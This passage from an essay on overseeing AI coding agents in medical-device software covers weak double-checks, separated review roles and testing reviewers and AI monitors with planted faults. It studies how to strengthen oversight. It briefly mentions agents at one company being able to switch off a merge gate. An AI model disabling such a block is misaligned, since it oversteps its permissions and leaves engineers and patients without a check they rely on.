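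This is why extra sign-offs usually don't help much. In the first calculation, ten faulty changes reach the approver. Even if each approver independently caught 10% of the faulty changes they saw, it would take seven approvers to get that number below five. In practice, approvers often read the same test report and see one another's approvals. If the report doesn't mention a second alarm, the seventh approver has no more reason to think of it than the first did. An engineer who tests a real pump with two alarms provides evidence that wasn't in the report.

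Hospitals have a similar problem when a second nurse checks a medicine. In *Medication errors during simulated paediatric resuscitations*, 29 errors got past such a check, and in 14 of these cases the nurses had checked the incorrect step but not recognised it as wrong. *Analysis of omission of antimicrobial doses in Intensive Care Units* cites a systematic review that found insufficient evidence that double-checking leads to fewer errors than single-checking. Many of the studies didn't establish whether the second person had checked independently.

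### Who does what for the infusion pump

The medical software standard leaves decisions about independence to the pump's manufacturer. The table gives one possible arrangement, with a planted fault to test each person. It also includes a tester, who is outside the four roles but supplies much of the evidence that the people in those roles use.

| Role | Who holds it | What they need | Planted fault |
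|---|---|---|---|
| Tester | An engineer who hasn't seen the agent's code or tests | The requirement, the hazard analysis and a real pump | A pump version with one timer for all alarms |
| Reviewer | An engineer who didn't prompt the agent | The requirement, a small diff, a specific question and enough time | A change that omits one sentence of the requirement |
| Approver of actions | The engineer who prompted the agent | A sandbox and a report of what the command will change | A harmless command displayed as a dangerous one |
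| Approver of the release | A named engineer outside the development team | Test reports for the exact version, a test pump and the power to refuse | A set of reports with one required test missing |
| Monitor | An engineer who follows pumps in use | Logs of both the air sensor and the sound, and the power to halt a rollout | A copied log with air in the tube but no alarm |
| Escalation handler | A safety engineer with access to clinical staff | The unclear sentence, the possible interpretations and the hazard analysis | A case in which the agent recommends an unsafe answer |

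A small manufacturer can combine some of these jobs. The safety engineer could also monitor pumps in use, and two engineers could each review the work of the other's agents. But the person who prompted an agent to make a change shouldn't test, review or release that change.

Giving the reviewer a specific question, such as when the pump might wrongly stay silent, could make a large difference. In *Checking it twice*, White, Trbovich and colleagues (2010) had chemotherapy nurses use two different checklists to look for medication errors in a simulation. According to ECRI's *Independent double checks worth the effort if used judiciously and properly*, the nurses caught 80% of wrong-patient errors when the checklist prompted them to verify the patient's identity and 15% when it didn't.

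The people in these roles also need to stay able to do the job. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) recommends that reviewers regularly practise without AI. It also recommends that they record their own judgement before seeing the AI's, much as Tufano and colleagues advised. It suggests comparing how often a person overrules the AI with how often the AI is wrong. If an AI reviewer wrongly approves 5% of changes and the human reviewer never overrules it, the human adds nothing to those decisions.

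### Measuring the checks with planted faults

Airports already test their staff in this way. In threat image projection, software adds a picture of a weapon to the X-ray image of a real bag and tells the security officer afterwards that the threat was not real. Many countries require it, according to *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022). The method also gives officers practice at spotting threats they rarely see in real bags.

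Software companies have done less to test their reviewers. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) notes that Apollo Research has planted failures in agents' work to test the AI monitors at Anthropic and OpenAI, but no one has published a comparable test of the people who review what those monitors flag. The closest evidence is a study, cited in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026), of 36 people overseeing a coding agent. Participants were confident but missed defects that produced no visible error, because they ran generic checks instead of looking for signs of particular faults.

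At the pump manufacturer, someone outside the development team could take sound changes, put a known fault into some of them and keep a private list of which ones. The manufacturer should run every check on every change, even changes that an earlier check rejected. Otherwise it can't tell how much the checks overlap.

Suppose a team plants 20 faults, of which the tests catch 12 and the reviewer catches 10. If the tests also caught 9 of the reviewer's 10, the reviewer adds only one and 7 faults escape both checks. If the tests caught only 4 of those 10, the reviewer adds six and 2 faults escape. The reviewer's detection rate is 50% in both cases, but the reviewer is far more useful to the team in the second.

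The test also has to include changes without defects, so that it measures false alarms as well as misses. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (2026) recommends using cases that participants haven't seen before. The cases should resemble the work people would face if the automation failed, which may be less familiar than their everyday work.

The manufacturer should measure how quickly monitoring leads to a fix, as well as whether it detects the problem. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* divides the delay into the time until an AI monitor flags the problem, the time until a person reviews it, and the time until someone fixes it. If the software flags a silent pump within a minute but the engineer doesn't open the case for three days, a faster detector won't help much.

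### Costs and risks of planting faults

A planted fault could end up in a patient's pump. The safest approach is to plant it in a separate copy of the code that can't produce software for real pumps, but reviewers may then realise they are being tested and read more carefully than usual. Planting faults among ordinary pull requests is more realistic, but the merge gate must block those changes whatever the reviewer decides. That block would be unreliable if agents could switch it off, as they could at Bashi AI. An agent that reads the faulty code might also copy the mistake into another change.

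Planted faults can make the safety records misleading too. An assessor who finds an approval on a dangerous change needs to know that the change was part of an exercise, and the manufacturer must not count the exercise's result as evidence about the real product. Before each release, someone should confirm that the final version contains none of the planted faults on the list.

Measuring a reviewer's detection rate precisely enough to be useful also takes many hours. If a reviewer catches 10 of 20 planted faults, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 27% to 73%. If they catch 50 of 100, the range narrows to about 40% to 60%. Reviewing 100 faulty and 100 sound changes at 20 minutes each would take 67 hours. Five reviewers could split the work at about 13 hours each, but the result would then describe the team rather than any one person.

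Even a precise detection rate for planted faults may not apply to real ones. The detection rates in ECRI's list of studies on double-checking range from 15% to 95%, depending partly on the kind of error and the instructions. Riz à Porta and colleagues found that projected threat images sometimes looked unrealistic. The easiest faults to plant in code, such as a wrong number, may also be easier to find than a missing timer. The manufacturer should base its planted faults on mistakes its agents have made, including omissions.

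People may also change their behaviour if their jobs depend on the results. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* reports that airport officers who score below a set standard must take remedial training. At a software company, reviewers under similar pressure might warn one another about planted faults, or reject sound changes more often to be safe. It would be fairer to look first at the review conditions. If most reviewers miss the second alarm, the company probably needs a better checklist, smaller changes or another bench test.

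An option that takes less work is to record when the team discovers each real defect. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) proposes noting whether the team found the defect during review, after review but before use, or once the software was in use, and how serious it was. This puts no faulty code into the project and doesn't depend on invented examples. But, like any count of known failures, it leaves out defects that nobody has found.
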